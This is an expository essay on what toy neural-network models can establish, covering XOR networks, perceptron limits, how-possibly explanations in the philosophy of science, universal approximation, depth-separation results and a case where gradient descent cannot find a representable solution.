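# Toy models as existence proofs, counterexamples and how-possibly explanations in deep learning

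## What a simplified network can show, starting from XOR

Deep learning fits neural networks with several layers to data. A toy model in deep learning is a network, dataset or training rule made much simpler than those in use, so that researchers can work out its behaviour completely. Commercial networks have billions of adjustable numbers, far too many for anyone to follow by hand, while a toy network may have nine. With a network that small, a researcher can prove that something can happen, find an exception to a general claim, or show how a puzzling behaviour might arise. These results may not hold for a large network trained on real data. The smallest standard example, a function called XOR, is enough to show what a toy model can and cannot establish.

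XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. So (0,1) and (1,0) give 1, while (0,0) and (1,1) give 0.

### Why one linear unit fails

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias. A unit that does only this is linear (strictly, affine). With two inputs it computes

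f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

No choice of w₁, w₂ and b makes the linear unit f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b compute XOR. The outputs at (0,1) and (1,0) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the outputs at (0,0) and (1,1). Every affine f therefore satisfies f(0,1) + f(1,0) = f(0,0) + f(1,1), but XOR needs 2 on the left and 0 on the right. Outputting 1 only when f exceeds some threshold θ doesn't help, because the left side would have to exceed 2θ and the right side could not. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville show in the textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* that the linear unit with the smallest squared error on XOR has both weights equal to zero and outputs 0.5 for every input.

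XOR refutes the claim that one linear unit can compute any function of two binary inputs. The refutation does not extend to every kind of unit, because a unit that squares its weighted sum can compute XOR alone, as (x₁ − x₂)².

### Nine numbers that work

The usual repair is a hidden layer, a row of units between the inputs and the output. Stacking linear units gains nothing, since a linear function of a linear function is still linear, so each hidden unit also applies a nonlinear activation function to its sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: relu(z) = max(0, z). Two such units are enough for XOR:

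f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2 relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| Input | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | relu(0) = 0 | relu(−1) = 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | relu(1) = 1 | relu(0) = 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | relu(1) = 1 | relu(0) = 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | relu(2) = 2 | relu(1) = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

Goodfellow and colleagues print the same network and say that they specified the weights and then checked that the error was zero.

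The XOR example now contains all three uses of a toy model. XOR is a counterexample to the claim about single linear units, and one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. The nine numbers that specify the network (six weights, two zero biases and one nonzero bias) are an existence proof that a ReLU network with two hidden units can compute XOR. The network that an existence proof exhibits is called its witness. Anyone can check this witness in a minute, and no later experiment can overturn the proof.

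The hidden units give a different sort of result, an account of how a network could compute XOR. The second hidden unit is above zero only when both inputs are 1, and the output subtracts it twice, which cancels the 2 from the first unit. Philosophers of science call such an account a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation also includes the claim that the system in question really does it this way.

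### What training found instead

None of this involved training, and in practice people almost never choose a network's weights themselves. They choose a loss, a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on examples with known answers. For XOR the average squared error over the four inputs will do. Gradient descent then starts from small random weights, computes the direction in which a tiny change of all the weights would lower the loss fastest, takes a small step that way and repeats. With θ for all the weights and biases together, L for the loss and η for the step size (the learning rate), each step is

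θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

Training is this loop. The random start matters because hidden units that begin with equal weights receive equal updates and so remain identical.

The existence proof doesn't show whether the loop ends at the written weights, or at any weights that compute XOR. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a 1985 report that became a well-known book chapter in 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed that it can reach weights that compute XOR. They computed the gradient efficiently by passing error signals backward through the layers, a method now called backpropagation. Their units used a smooth S-shaped activation function instead of ReLU. In the run they report, a network with one hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output solved XOR after 558 sweeps through the four patterns.

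The trained network's weights were −6.4 from each input to the hidden unit, −4.2 from each input to the output, and −9.4 from the hidden unit to the output. Its hidden unit turns on when neither input is on. Rumelhart and colleagues also draw a network of the same shape with weights set by hand, whose hidden unit turns on when both inputs are on and suppresses the output. Both networks compute XOR, but anyone who had taken the hand-set network as a description of the trained one would have had the mechanism wrong, even though the problem has only four possible inputs and the network has a single hidden unit.

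Rumelhart and colleagues repeated the experiment hundreds of times, and two runs failed. Both used two hidden units without the direct connections, and both stopped with correct answers for (0,0) and (1,0) and an output of 0.5 for the other two inputs. They classed this as a local minimum, a point where no small change of the weights lowers the loss. A local minimum is spurious when a lower loss exists elsewhere, as it does here. With a learning rate of 0.5 or more, the network escaped this minimum. From these runs and other small problems, they concluded that such minima are "quite rare", but admitted that they did not know the frequency. This is decent evidence about small networks on small problems, though it is a much less exact result than the table above and took far more work.

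Training error is the error on the examples the network trained on, and test error is the error on new examples from the same source. The difference between them is the generalization gap. People usually care about test error, since a network that has only memorised its examples is of little use. XOR cannot illustrate this distinction because it has only four possible inputs and the network trains on all of them, leaving none for testing.

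Current language models are transformers, which are larger than the XOR network but use some of the same parts. Text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through alternating attention and feedforward layers. An attention layer mixes information between positions in the sequence, in proportions that the network computes from the vectors. A feedforward layer applies a network with one hidden layer to each position separately, much like the XOR network but with thousands of hidden units. Each layer adds its result to the vector already at each position, and the model uses the final vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. Gradient descent sets the weights here too.

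### What Minsky and Papert proved

The theorems in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) are more careful and more interesting than the popular claim that the book proved neural networks cannot compute XOR.

A perceptron, as Minsky and Papert define it, runs a set of yes-or-no tests on a picture, multiplies each result by a weight, adds everything up and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. If the tests could be anything, the definition would be empty, because one of them could be the answer itself. So they restricted the tests. In one family of perceptrons, each test may look at no more than a fixed number of points; in another, it may look only at points within a fixed diameter. Once a test may look at two points, a perceptron can easily compute XOR by including the test "both on" with a weight of −2. The difficulties arise when the pictures get larger while the limits on the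 tests stay fixed.

Their main example is connectedness, or whether a drawn figure is all in one piece. No perceptron with diameter-limited tests can decide it. The proof uses four long figures that differ only at their two ends. Start from a disconnected figure. Changing either end alone connects it, but changing both leaves it disconnected. The figures are several diameters long, so no test covers both ends, and the weighted total splits into a left part, a right part and a part that never changes. If each change alone raises the total past the threshold, then both together raise it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected. This is the XOR argument with the two ends of a figure in place of x₁ and x₂. A later chapter extends the result to tests that each depend on a limited number of points.

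Minsky and Papert's results ended the hope that a weighted vote over local evidence could recognise any pattern. They openly used a toy-model strategy, choosing "the simplest machines we could find" that still did something nontrivial in parallel, and said they were not proposing these machines as models of the brain.

Readers concluded much more than the proofs showed. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that the proofs came to stand for the view that neural nets could make no further progress and should be abandoned. He attributes that reading to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach based on explicit symbols and rules, and to its control of resources and authority. Papert (1988), who co-wrote *Perceptrons*, had already written in *One AI or Many?* that readers took the book as proof that the neural net approach was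 dead, when it had demonstrated "something much less than this". He also wrote that more than half of the book was about things perceptrons can do.

A theorem about restricted networks was taken as a verdict on networks in general. Minsky and Papert knew that the mathematics alone did not justify this conclusion. According to Rumelhart and colleagues, Minsky and Papert had pointed out that with enough hidden units, there is always some internal recoding of the inputs that supports any required mapping. Networks without hidden units had a learning rule guaranteed to find a solution whenever one exists, but nobody had an equally dependable rule for networks with them. Backpropagation did not provide that guarantee either, but it produced training runs that succeeded.

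### Which part is the toy

XOR is simple in every way, but many toy models are simple in only one respect. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists four components of any deep learning system: the architecture, the data, the task (the loss) and the learning rule. A researcher can simplify any of them. In his February 2026 blog post *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, Ziming Liu uses two, the network and the data, to sort research into four zones.

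| | Simple network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple data** | Zone 1: much of machine-learning theory | Zone 2: real language models on small, controlled tasks |
| **Complex data** | Zone 3: a simple network as a test of whether the data have some structure, such as a symmetry | Zone 4: mainstream AI |

Liu counts anything outside Zone 4 as a toy model. The scheme is useful, but it has no place for a simplified training rule, and it stretches the word "toy" by including Zone 2. Nobody can fully work out what a real language model does, even on a very simple task, so a Zone 2 result lacks the completeness of the XOR analysis. Toy models are contrasted below with trained models, meaning networks whose weights came from gradient-based training on realistic data. The XOR network of 1985 is still a toy by that standard because, although training found its weights, the data was not realistic.

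Liu also states the standard complaint against toy models, that what works in the toy may fail in the real model or may work there for entirely different reasons. The two hidden units, one detecting "both" and the other "neither", already illustrate the second problem. His remedy is to interpolate, moving from the toy towards the real model one feature at a time and looking for the point where the behaviour changes. In one project he supervised, an image-generating model showed an odd phenomenon on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A student reproduced the phenomenon in a small network on two-dimensional data, but could not tell whether the mechanism was the same. Liu suggested keeping a full-scale network and cutting the data to ten images, one per class. This seems like the right approach, but it gives up much of what made the toy attractive, since each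 step requires a new experiment on a system that is harder to understand than the last.

Simon and colleagues describe deep learning theory as having moved from a largely mathematical study of what is possible towards a science that explains and predicts real systems. People still cite possibility results in arguments about trained models, so it matters what a counterexample, an existence proof or a how-possibly explanation each lets us conclude about such a model. It also matters why these results are so much easier to obtain than claims about the trained model itself. Four lines of arithmetic settled what a network can represent, while the frequency of training failures remained uncertain after hundreds of runs.

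## How-possibly explanations in the philosophy of science

The hand-set XOR network provides a how-possibly explanation. Philosophers of science have argued about the value of such explanations since the 1950s, mostly using examples from history, biology and economics. They disagree about whether a how-possibly explanation has value of its own or is an ordinary explanation that still lacks evidence. On the second view, most toy models are unfinished explanations.

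### From Dray to "possibly, p because q"

William Dray, a philosopher of history, introduced how-possibly explanation in 1957. On Carl Hempel's account, the leading one at the time, an explanation derives an event from laws and initial conditions and so shows that it had to happen. Dray thought that people often want to know instead what was wrong with their reason for believing that the event could not happen. Suppose a letter posted in Vienna in the morning reaches Lisbon by evening. Learning that a friend took it along on an afternoon flight removes the puzzle, though the flight did not make the letter's arrival inevitable. As the philosopher Philippe Verreault-Julien explains in *Understanding With Models*, Dray required such an explanation to cite a condition that actually held and without which the event could not have happened, so the flight must really have taken place.

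Hempel replied that Dray had found a difference only between the people who ask for explanations. Someone who thinks an event impossible may want the information presented differently, but the explanation they need has the same logical form. Hempel did recognise *potential explanations*, arguments of the right form whose premises may be false or unconfirmed. As evidence accumulates, a potential explanation comes closer to being an actual one. Many later writers used Dray's term for Hempel's idea, treating a how-possibly explanation as an incomplete how-actually explanation. Resnik wrote in 1991 that the two differ only in their degree of empirical support, and Craver in 2006 described how-possibly models as loosely constrained conjectures about a mechanism.

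Verreault-Julien thinks the two differ in what they state:

- how-actually: p because q
- how-possibly: ♦(p because q)

Here p is the thing to explain, q is what explains it, and the diamond means "it is possible that". Whatever is actually so is also possible, so a true how-actually explanation implies the corresponding how-possibly explanation, but not the other way round.

The difference from Hempel's view matters when the evidence goes against q. If how-possibly explanations are incomplete how-actually ones, as Hempel held, the hand-set XOR network is a failed hypothesis about the trained network. On Verreault-Julien's account, it remains true that a network could compute XOR because a hidden unit detects "both", whatever the trained network does. We can therefore have excellent evidence for a how-possibly explanation and none for the corresponding how-actually explanation, or even evidence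 that the real cause was something else.

This does not make every how-possibly explanation true. Both p and q must be possible, in the same sense of "possible" that the explanation uses. A solid uranium sphere more than a kilometre across is logically possible but physically impossible, because a chain reaction would start long before the sphere got that big. A gold sphere of that size is physically possible, even if the universe contains none. A physical how-possibly explanation that cites the uranium sphere is therefore false, even though it claims only a possibility.

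Verreault-Julien also distinguishes a model from the explanation it gives us reasons to believe. He uses this distinction to answer van Riel, who objected in 2015 that many successful models describe things that cannot exist. For example, physicists treat water as a collection of particles for some purposes and as a continuous medium for others, and water cannot be both. Verreault-Julien replies that the possibility operator (◇) applies to a claim about the world, not to the model's assumptions. That seems right, but it leaves open what makes a model good evidence for the claim, a question he deliberately does not try to settle.

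### Schelling's checkerboard

Nearly everyone in this debate discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation from the 1970s. *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain* (Verreault-Julien, 2023) describes a version in which two types of agent live on the squares of a checkerboard. Each agent has up to eight neighbours and is content if at least 30% of them are of its own type, which means at least three if it has eight neighbours. A discontent agent moves to a square where this condition holds.

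These preferences don't require segregation. If the two types alternated like the colours on a chessboard, an agent away from the edge would have four neighbours of its own type and four of the other, and everyone would be content. But from a random start, one move can set off another. If an agent has three like neighbours out of eight and one of the three leaves, two out of seven remain, which is 29%, and the agent now wants to move as well. When it settles elsewhere, it lowers the share of like neighbours for any agents of the other type nearby, and some of those may leave in turn. The board typically ends up segregated, although no agent wanted that.

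Before Schelling, many people thought that segregation on this scale required strong discriminatory preferences. Write s for segregation and r for strong prejudice. The belief was that s without r is impossible:

¬♦(s and not r).

The checkerboard is evidence for ♦(s and not r), which contradicts it. Verreault-Julien points out that this fits Dray's account badly. Nobody had doubted that segregation happens, so there was no belief in its impossibility to remove, and mild preferences are not a necessary condition of segregation. People had thought it impossible, or at least unlikely, that mild preferences could cause segregation.

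In 2009, Till Grüne-Yanoff called Schelling's checkerboard a *minimal model*, meaning one that does not resemble any real system, need not obey natural laws and does not isolate any real factor. Schelling called the tokens neighbours and gave them preferences, but he didn't argue that they were like families in an actual city. As Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) recount in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Grüne-Yanoff holds that we can still learn from such a model. He defines learning as a justified change in confidence in a hypothesis about the world. If the model presents a credible case of Y without X, we should become less confident that Y requires X. The term "credible" comes from the economist Robert Sugden, who compared good models to realistic novels, in which the events never happened but are consistent with each other and with what we know about how people behave.

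This result counts against the claim that segregation never happens without strong prejudice, but not against the claim that it usually comes from strong prejudice, and it leaves open what happened in Chicago. According to Verreault-Julien, segregation emerges under many variations of the model, but the outcome is sensitive to whether agents have a sharp threshold or a preference that changes gradually. That sensitivity would be a serious problem for an explanation of segregation in a particular city. It matters much less for refuting the "never" claim, because that takes only one credible case.

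### Where the link to the world comes from

If a minimal model resembles nothing, it is odd that it should change anyone's mind about real cities. Fumagalli presses this objection in *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015) and at greater length in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016). He argues that the defenders never say which properties of a minimal model do the teaching. On his view, we learn nothing about a real target unless we add information or assumptions about that target. (Emily Sullivan's term for missing evidence of this kind, in her work on machine learning, is link uncertainty.)

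Defenders reply that judgements of credibility already draw on such information. As Suzuki and Sugawara report, Grüne-Yanoff and Ylwa Sjölin Wirling now require that the scenario be coherent and that competent people with the relevant background knowledge find it plausible. In Schelling's case this knowledge is ordinary. People often care who their neighbours are, they can move, and each move changes two neighbourhoods. This seems a good answer to the charge that we learn nothing, but defenders who give it concede much of Fumagalli's point. The checkerboard justifies a belief about cities only when combined with a little knowledge of people, and even then only the modest belief that segregation could arise this way.

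Credibility is also a shaky standard. The plot of a realistic novel can be impossible given the train timetable, and many true stories sound incredible. Sjölin Wirling challenges the step from credibility to possibility in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*. In *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, she suggests that scientists build models as relevantly similar counterparts of real systems and use what actually happens in the model to learn what could happen in the target. This is a more promising basis, but it again requires similarity to a target, which minimal models lack by definition.

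Theory can also provide the link. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2018) call a toy model *embedded* if it belongs to a well-confirmed theory and *autonomous* if it does not. In mechanics, for example, a simple model in which falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared is wrong about feathers because it leaves out the air. But physicists know how gravity and air resistance combine, so they can identify exactly what the model gets right about a feather, namely the pull of gravity. Nobody has comparable rules for how the checkerboard's mild preferences combine with income, housing policy and institutional discrimination to produce the residential pattern of an actual city. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that embedded toy models can yield how-actually understanding, while some autonomous ones, including the checkerboard, yield only how-possibly understanding.

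By this standard, most toy models in deep learning are autonomous. Researchers know the rule that updates a large network's weights, and it is often the same rule as in a small one, but they have no well-confirmed theory of how a mechanism from the small network would combine with everything else in the large one.

James Nguyen defended a stronger reading of autonomous toy models in 2020. He accepts that we shouldn't apply the checkerboard's result directly to Chicago, but argues that we should translate it into the weaker claim that a city whose residents have mild preferences about their neighbours is *susceptible* to segregation. This claim can be true even if other causes prevent segregation. Nguyen thinks such models plausibly give how-actually explanations.

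Verreault-Julien agrees that the susceptibility may be real but denies that this is enough to explain the outcome, because a disposition can exist without causing anything. If a builder takes out a fragile window, its fragility does not explain why it is gone. Similarly, a city may be susceptible to segregation through mild preferences but have become segregated because of housing law. Then p and q are both true and "p because q" is false, though ♦(p because q) is still true. This is the more convincing position. It also identifies an easy mistake, which is to find the ingredients of a mechanism in a real system and conclude that the mechanism produced the outcome.

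### Two meanings of "could"

Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff ask philosophers to distinguish two meanings of "could". Something is *epistemically possible* if nothing we know rules it out, and *objectively possible* if it could be the case given how the world is, regardless of what anyone knows. Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, illustrates the difference. Nobody has published an accepted proof or a counterexample, so both its truth and its falsity are epistemically possible, although one of them is mathematically impossible.

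*How-possibly explanations in economics* (Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien, 2021) gives an example of each kind from economic modelling. Until the 1970s, economists explained trade by differences between countries, such as differences in technology. This made it hard to explain why similar countries sold each other similar goods, like cars. In 1979 Paul Krugman built a simple model in which trade arises without such differences, because producing on a larger scale is cheaper. His explanation was epistemically possible because it fitted the trade data and nothing economists knew excluded it. It was a candidate for the actual explanation and still had to be tested. When Krugman received the economics Nobel in 2008, the prize committee acknowledged that the tests had produced mixed results.

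The other example is a 2002 simulation by Robert Axelrod and colleagues. Their agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Some agents had fixed neighbours on a map. Others had partners drawn at random, either in every round or once at the start. Agents with permanent random partners did as well as agents with permanent neighbours, and both did better than agents who kept changing partners. When the simulation appeared, everyone knew that people did not live in permanent random networks, so the model was epistemically impossible as an explanation of actual human cooperation. It was still valuable because it showed that cooperation without geographic clusters is objectively possible, which contradicted the assumption that clusters were necessary.

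People overstate a modelling result when they shift from one meaning to the other. Axelrod and colleagues' result supports "cooperation could arise in permanent random networks". Read carelessly, the same sentence suggests that such networks might be why people cooperate, which was already known to be false. A subtler version of this mistake combines two true statements. Suppose a small network demonstrates that a mechanism is objectively possible, and nobody has looked for that mechanism in a certain large model. Then "networks can work this way" and "for all we know, this model does" are both true. Together they sound like evidence about the large model, but the demonstration was in a different network, and the second statement is true only because nobody has looked.

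In *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling* (2023), Verreault-Julien raises a further problem with epistemic possibility. The less we know, the fewer possibilities we can exclude. If how-possibly explanations are valuable because they are epistemically possible, then knowing less would increase the number of valuable explanations. An explanation therefore deserves very little attention until it has been tested against data that could have ruled it out, and more attention the more such data it is consistent with.

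### Does anything go?

One complaint about how-possibly explanation is that it demands too little of modellers, because any story will do if it only has to be possible. Philosophers call the bad cases just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's children's tales, such as the one about how the camel got its hump.

Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien answer that a possibility claim is either true or false, and that a false one is worthless. Their example is the electric car that General Motors discontinued in 2002. It is logically possible that the company acted under pressure from the Catholic organisation Opus Dei, but they argue that it is not economically possible, because Opus Dei lacked the economic influence to stop a major company from pursuing a viable project. Modellers therefore have to say which sense of "possible" they mean, and the weakest senses are usually the least informative.

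A model that includes a possible cause can still fail as a how-possibly explanation. Krugman published another model in 1991, in which economies of scale and transport costs lead industry to cluster in some regions. Critics complained that these factors could not explain why industry clusters in one region rather than another. The model may well explain how clustering could arise, but nothing in it could favour one place over another. A how-possibly explanation has to account for the difference that the question asks about. If it is meant to refute a claim that something is necessary, someone should also hold that claim, and the model has to meet the claim's conditions.

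A recent use of the framework shows that meeting a claim's conditions can be hard. Suzuki and Sugawara treat large language models as minimal models of human language, without assuming any resemblance to the brain. Some linguists hold that children could not acquire complex grammar from the limited speech they hear without strong innate biases. Suzuki and Sugawara argue that a language model that learns a grammatical pattern without such biases may serve as a counterexample. But they note that current language models train on thousands of times more text than a child typically encounters. Their success therefore does not contradict a claim about learning from limited speech. A model that learned the pattern from a child-sized amount of text would be a much better counterexample.

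Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien acknowledge that their answer to "anything goes" leaves aside how anyone comes to know that a possibility claim is true. They give conditions for a good how-possibly explanation but no procedure for checking whether a given one meets them. This is a serious omission in economics, since people who disagree about what is economically possible will disagree about which models succeed. In mathematics, a proof or a table like the one for XOR settles whether a possibility claim is true. But economists have argued for decades about whether mathematical possibility is the kind that matters.

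### Showing that and showing how

They disagreed about general equilibrium, a state in which supply equals demand in every market at once. Adam Smith's idea that self-interested trade can serve everyone seemed to require that such a state be possible. In the 1870s Léon Walras wrote down equations for it, and the main argument that they had a solution was that there were as many equations as unknowns. This doesn't prove that a solution exists, since x² + 1 = 0 is one equation with one unknown and no real number solves it. In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that an equilibrium exists if, among other things, production has no increasing returns to scale, consumers always prefer some other bundle of goods to the one they have, and everyone starts with some of every good. Because the last assumption was unrealistic, they then proved a second theorem that replaced it with some additional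 assumptions.

Arrow and Debreu showed that an equilibrium is possible, but their proof doesn't describe a process by which buyers and sellers would reach it. The economist Frank Hahn, who admired the theory, called it "very weak on how it comes about". It is an existence proof without a witness, since it doesn't exhibit a set of equilibrium prices. Mark Blaug complained that economists had replaced an economic problem with a mathematical one about an imaginary economy. Wade Hands disagrees. He argues that although no economy is perfectly competitive, one that was would break no law of logic or nature, and some sectors, such as agriculture, come close. Verreault-Julien even counts the proof as a mathematical how-possibly explanation, because it shows which assumptions are enough to guarantee an equilibrium. That is a fair use of the term, but the proof still doesn't explain how an economy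 could get to equilibrium.

Evolutionary biology offers a case in which the model does show *how*. Animals of the same species often settle fights by display, without injuring each other. Biologists wondered whether such restraint could last if selection acted only on individuals and not on groups. In the Hawk-Dove game, which goes back to work by John Maynard Smith and George Price in 1973, animals of equal strength compete for a resource worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury costs C, which is more than V. A dove displays and retreats from a hawk. Two hawks each get (V − C)/2 on average, two doves each get V/2, and when a hawk meets a dove the hawk gets V and the dove gets 0. If a share h of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are

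hawk: h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V

dove: (1 − h)V/2.

Hawks and doves have equal average payoffs when the share of hawks, h, equals V/C. With V = 2 and C = 10, a fifth of the animals are hawks, and both types average 0.8. If hawks become more common, they meet and injure each other more often, so doves do better and the share of hawks falls. If hawks become rarer, they mostly meet doves and do well, so their share rises. The model shows step by step how restraint can survive without group selection, and it also shows that more severe injuries would mean fewer hawks. It does not establish that deer or any other animals actually refrain from fighting for this reason.

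Brainard (2020), in *How to Explain How-Possibly*, builds this difference into the definition. A how-possibly explanation must relieve an "imaginative frustration", so that the person who receives it knows that the state of affairs is possible and can also imagine how it could come about. The drawback is that success then depends on the audience, and the same model could explain something to one reader but not to another. But Brainard is right that a person can know that something is possible and remain just as puzzled as before, even when the proof has a witness. The nine numbers of the XOR network settle both questions only because a person can read them. A network with a million weights could prove just as conclusively that some function is computable without giving anyone an idea of how the network computes it.

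## Four strengths of claim, from representable to actual

"A neural network can do this" may mean only that suitable weights exist, or that training tends to find them. This section distinguishes four versions of the claim. Let f be the function that the network should compute, N(θ) the function it computes with weights θ, and train(θ₀, f) the weights that training on examples of f reaches from initial weights θ₀.

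| Claim | In words | With quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Representable | Some weights compute f | ∃θ: N(θ) = f |
| Reachable | Training finds such weights from some start | ∃θ₀: N(train(θ₀, f)) = f |
| Reliable | On every task in a stated class F, training from a random start finds such weights with high probability | ∀f ∈ F: Pr[N(train(θ₀, f)) = f] ≥ 1 − δ |
| Actual | This particular trained network, with weights θ*, computes f | N(θ*) = f |

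The probability is over the random start and any random choice of examples, and δ is a small number such as 0.01. If an approximation is good enough, "= f" becomes "within ε of f".

A reliable function is also reachable, because training that succeeds with positive probability succeeds from at least one start. A reachable function is also representable, because the weights at the end of training compute it. If training on f produced a network that computes f, then f is both reachable and representable. But f may not belong to a class on which training is reliable, since one success may be luck or may depend on settings that suit only that task. Reliability also doesn't guarantee that a given network succeeded, although a 99% success rate is a good reason to expect it.

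The XOR results fall into different rows of the table. The hand-picked weights show that XOR is representable, and the 1985 training run is a case of actual success. Many repeats of that experiment are evidence of reliability on one task. The old learning rule for networks without hidden units is reliable in the full sense, because it always finds a solution if one exists.

If no weights compute f, no training method can learn it, which is why Minsky and Papert's impossibility theorems were so decisive for the machines they covered.

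The claims can also be about a mechanism rather than a function. The mechanism of the hand-set XOR network is representable, but the network trained in 1985 did not use it. Testing the four possible inputs is enough to show that the trained network computes XOR, but finding its mechanism required looking at the weights.

Reachability, as defined, holds trivially if training starts at a solution, because the loss is already at its minimum, the gradient is zero, and the parameters don't move. A reachability result is therefore interesting only if the starting parameters don't already encode the solution. One way to ensure this is to require a single starting point that works for every function in a class (∃θ₀ ∀f), instead of allowing a different one for each function (∀f ∃θ₀).

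### What universal approximation guarantees

The best-known result about what networks can represent is the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko proved a version in 1989, and Hornik and colleagues proved another at about the same time. Take any continuous function f on the cube [0,1]ᵈ and any error ε > 0. Then there are a number n and weights θ such that a network with one hidden layer of n units stays within ε of f everywhere on the cube:

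∀f ∀ε ∃n ∃θ: |N(θ)(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the cube.

In a network with one input, each ReLU unit adds one bend to an otherwise straight graph, so the network can approximate any curve by joining points on it with straight segments. For f(x) = x² between 0 and 1, ten equal segments use ten units and give an error of at most 0.0025.

The order of the quantifiers allows n to depend on both f and ε, and the theorem does not limit how large n can get. A grid with ten divisions along each axis has 10 cells for one input but 10²⁰ for twenty inputs, so the obvious extension of the segment method soon becomes impractical. The theorem also does not address training, since it includes neither examples nor a learning rule. Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate every continuous function, but this does not make polynomial fitting a good way to recognise faces.

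Later work fixed the width and let the number of layers grow. Park, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation* that for ReLU networks with p inputs and q outputs, the smallest sufficient width is exactly the larger of p + 1 and q. For example, a network that turns 784 pixels into 10 scores needs 785 units per layer. The formula holds when the error has to be small only on average, but fails when the error has to be small at every point. This result, too, concerns only what networks can represent.

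### Ten folds of a tent

Since one hidden layer can already approximate any continuous function, the case for more layers has to rest on cost. The standard example uses the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back again:

T(x) = 2x for 0 ≤ x ≤ ½, and T(x) = 2(1 − x) for ½ < x ≤ 1.

On this interval T(x) = 2 relu(x) − 4 relu(x − ½), so two ReLU units compute it. As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the graph of T(T(x)) forms a whole tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) falls from 1 to 0, and the graph forms a second tent. T(T(x)) therefore has four straight pieces. Each further application of T doubles the number, so k applications give 2ᵏ pieces.

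With k = 10, a network with ten hidden layers of two units each, 20 ReLUs in all, computes a function with 1,024 straight pieces. It can produce this many because each added layer can multiply the number of bends. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one bend, so computing the same function, which has 1,023 bends, takes at least 1,023 units. With k = 20, the deep network has 40 units, while a network with one hidden layer needs more than a million.

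This count concerns exact computation, and a small shallow network might still come close. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, ruled this out by counting how often each function crosses the height ½. The ten-fold tent crosses it 1,024 times, which divides the line into 1,025 intervals on which the function is alternately below and above ½. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 101 straight pieces, each of which crosses ½ at most once, so it has at most 102 such intervals. Telgarsky's lemma gives the share of the tent's intervals on which the network is on the wrong side throughout:

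share ≥ ½(1 − 2 × 102/1,025) ≈ 0.40.

Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the shallow network does little better.

Telgarsky's general theorem also covers deeper networks. For every k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate with an average error below 1/64. A later version in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reduces the depth of the deeper network from order k³ to order k². The monograph adds that such theorems prove that depth helps for some explicit functions.

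These functions may be rare. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) showed that deep networks can have exponentially many linear pieces, but left open what fraction of possible weights gives a particular number. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) partly answered this question. With random initial weights, the average number of pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units, and experiments suggest that it stays far below the exponential maximum after training. The tent-map weights are therefore very unusual, so they are poor evidence about most networks.

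### When gradient descent cannot find the folds

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, asked whether training can find solutions of this folded kind. They built a classification problem from the Cantor set. To construct it, we remove the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining interval, and so on. After n rounds, 2ⁿ intervals remain, each 3⁻ⁿ long. Half of the examples are positive and come from these intervals. In the hardest version, all the negative examples come from the gaps removed in the last round.

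A deep network can solve the problem by laying the two halves of the set on top of each other once per round, and 2n + 1 layers of 10 units are enough. A network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units. Their argument that training fails considers a deep network at its random starting weights:

1. All the examples lie in the intervals that remained after n − 1 rounds. The total length of these intervals is (2/3)ⁿ⁻¹, which is tiny for large n.
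2. The places where the network bends are few and random, so with high probability none of them falls inside these intervals. The network is then a straight line on each interval.
3. Within each interval, positive and negative examples are equally common and have the same average position, the midpoint.
4. With the loss and starting weights that they chose, the derivative of the loss for any one weight is an average of −y(a + bx), where y is the label, +1 or −1, and a and b are constant on each interval. By step 3, the averages of y and of xy are both zero on each interval, so the whole gradient is zero.

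For 50 rounds and a network with 101 layers of 100 units, their bound gives a probability of at least 99% that the gradient is exactly zero at the start. Gradient descent on the exact loss then never changes the parameters, although a network a tenth as wide could represent a perfect solution. This refutes the idea that gradient descent will find whatever a network can represent. However, the learning problem is unrealistic because its smallest intervals are about 10⁻²⁴ long, and ordinary double-precision numbers are far too coarse to tell them apart.

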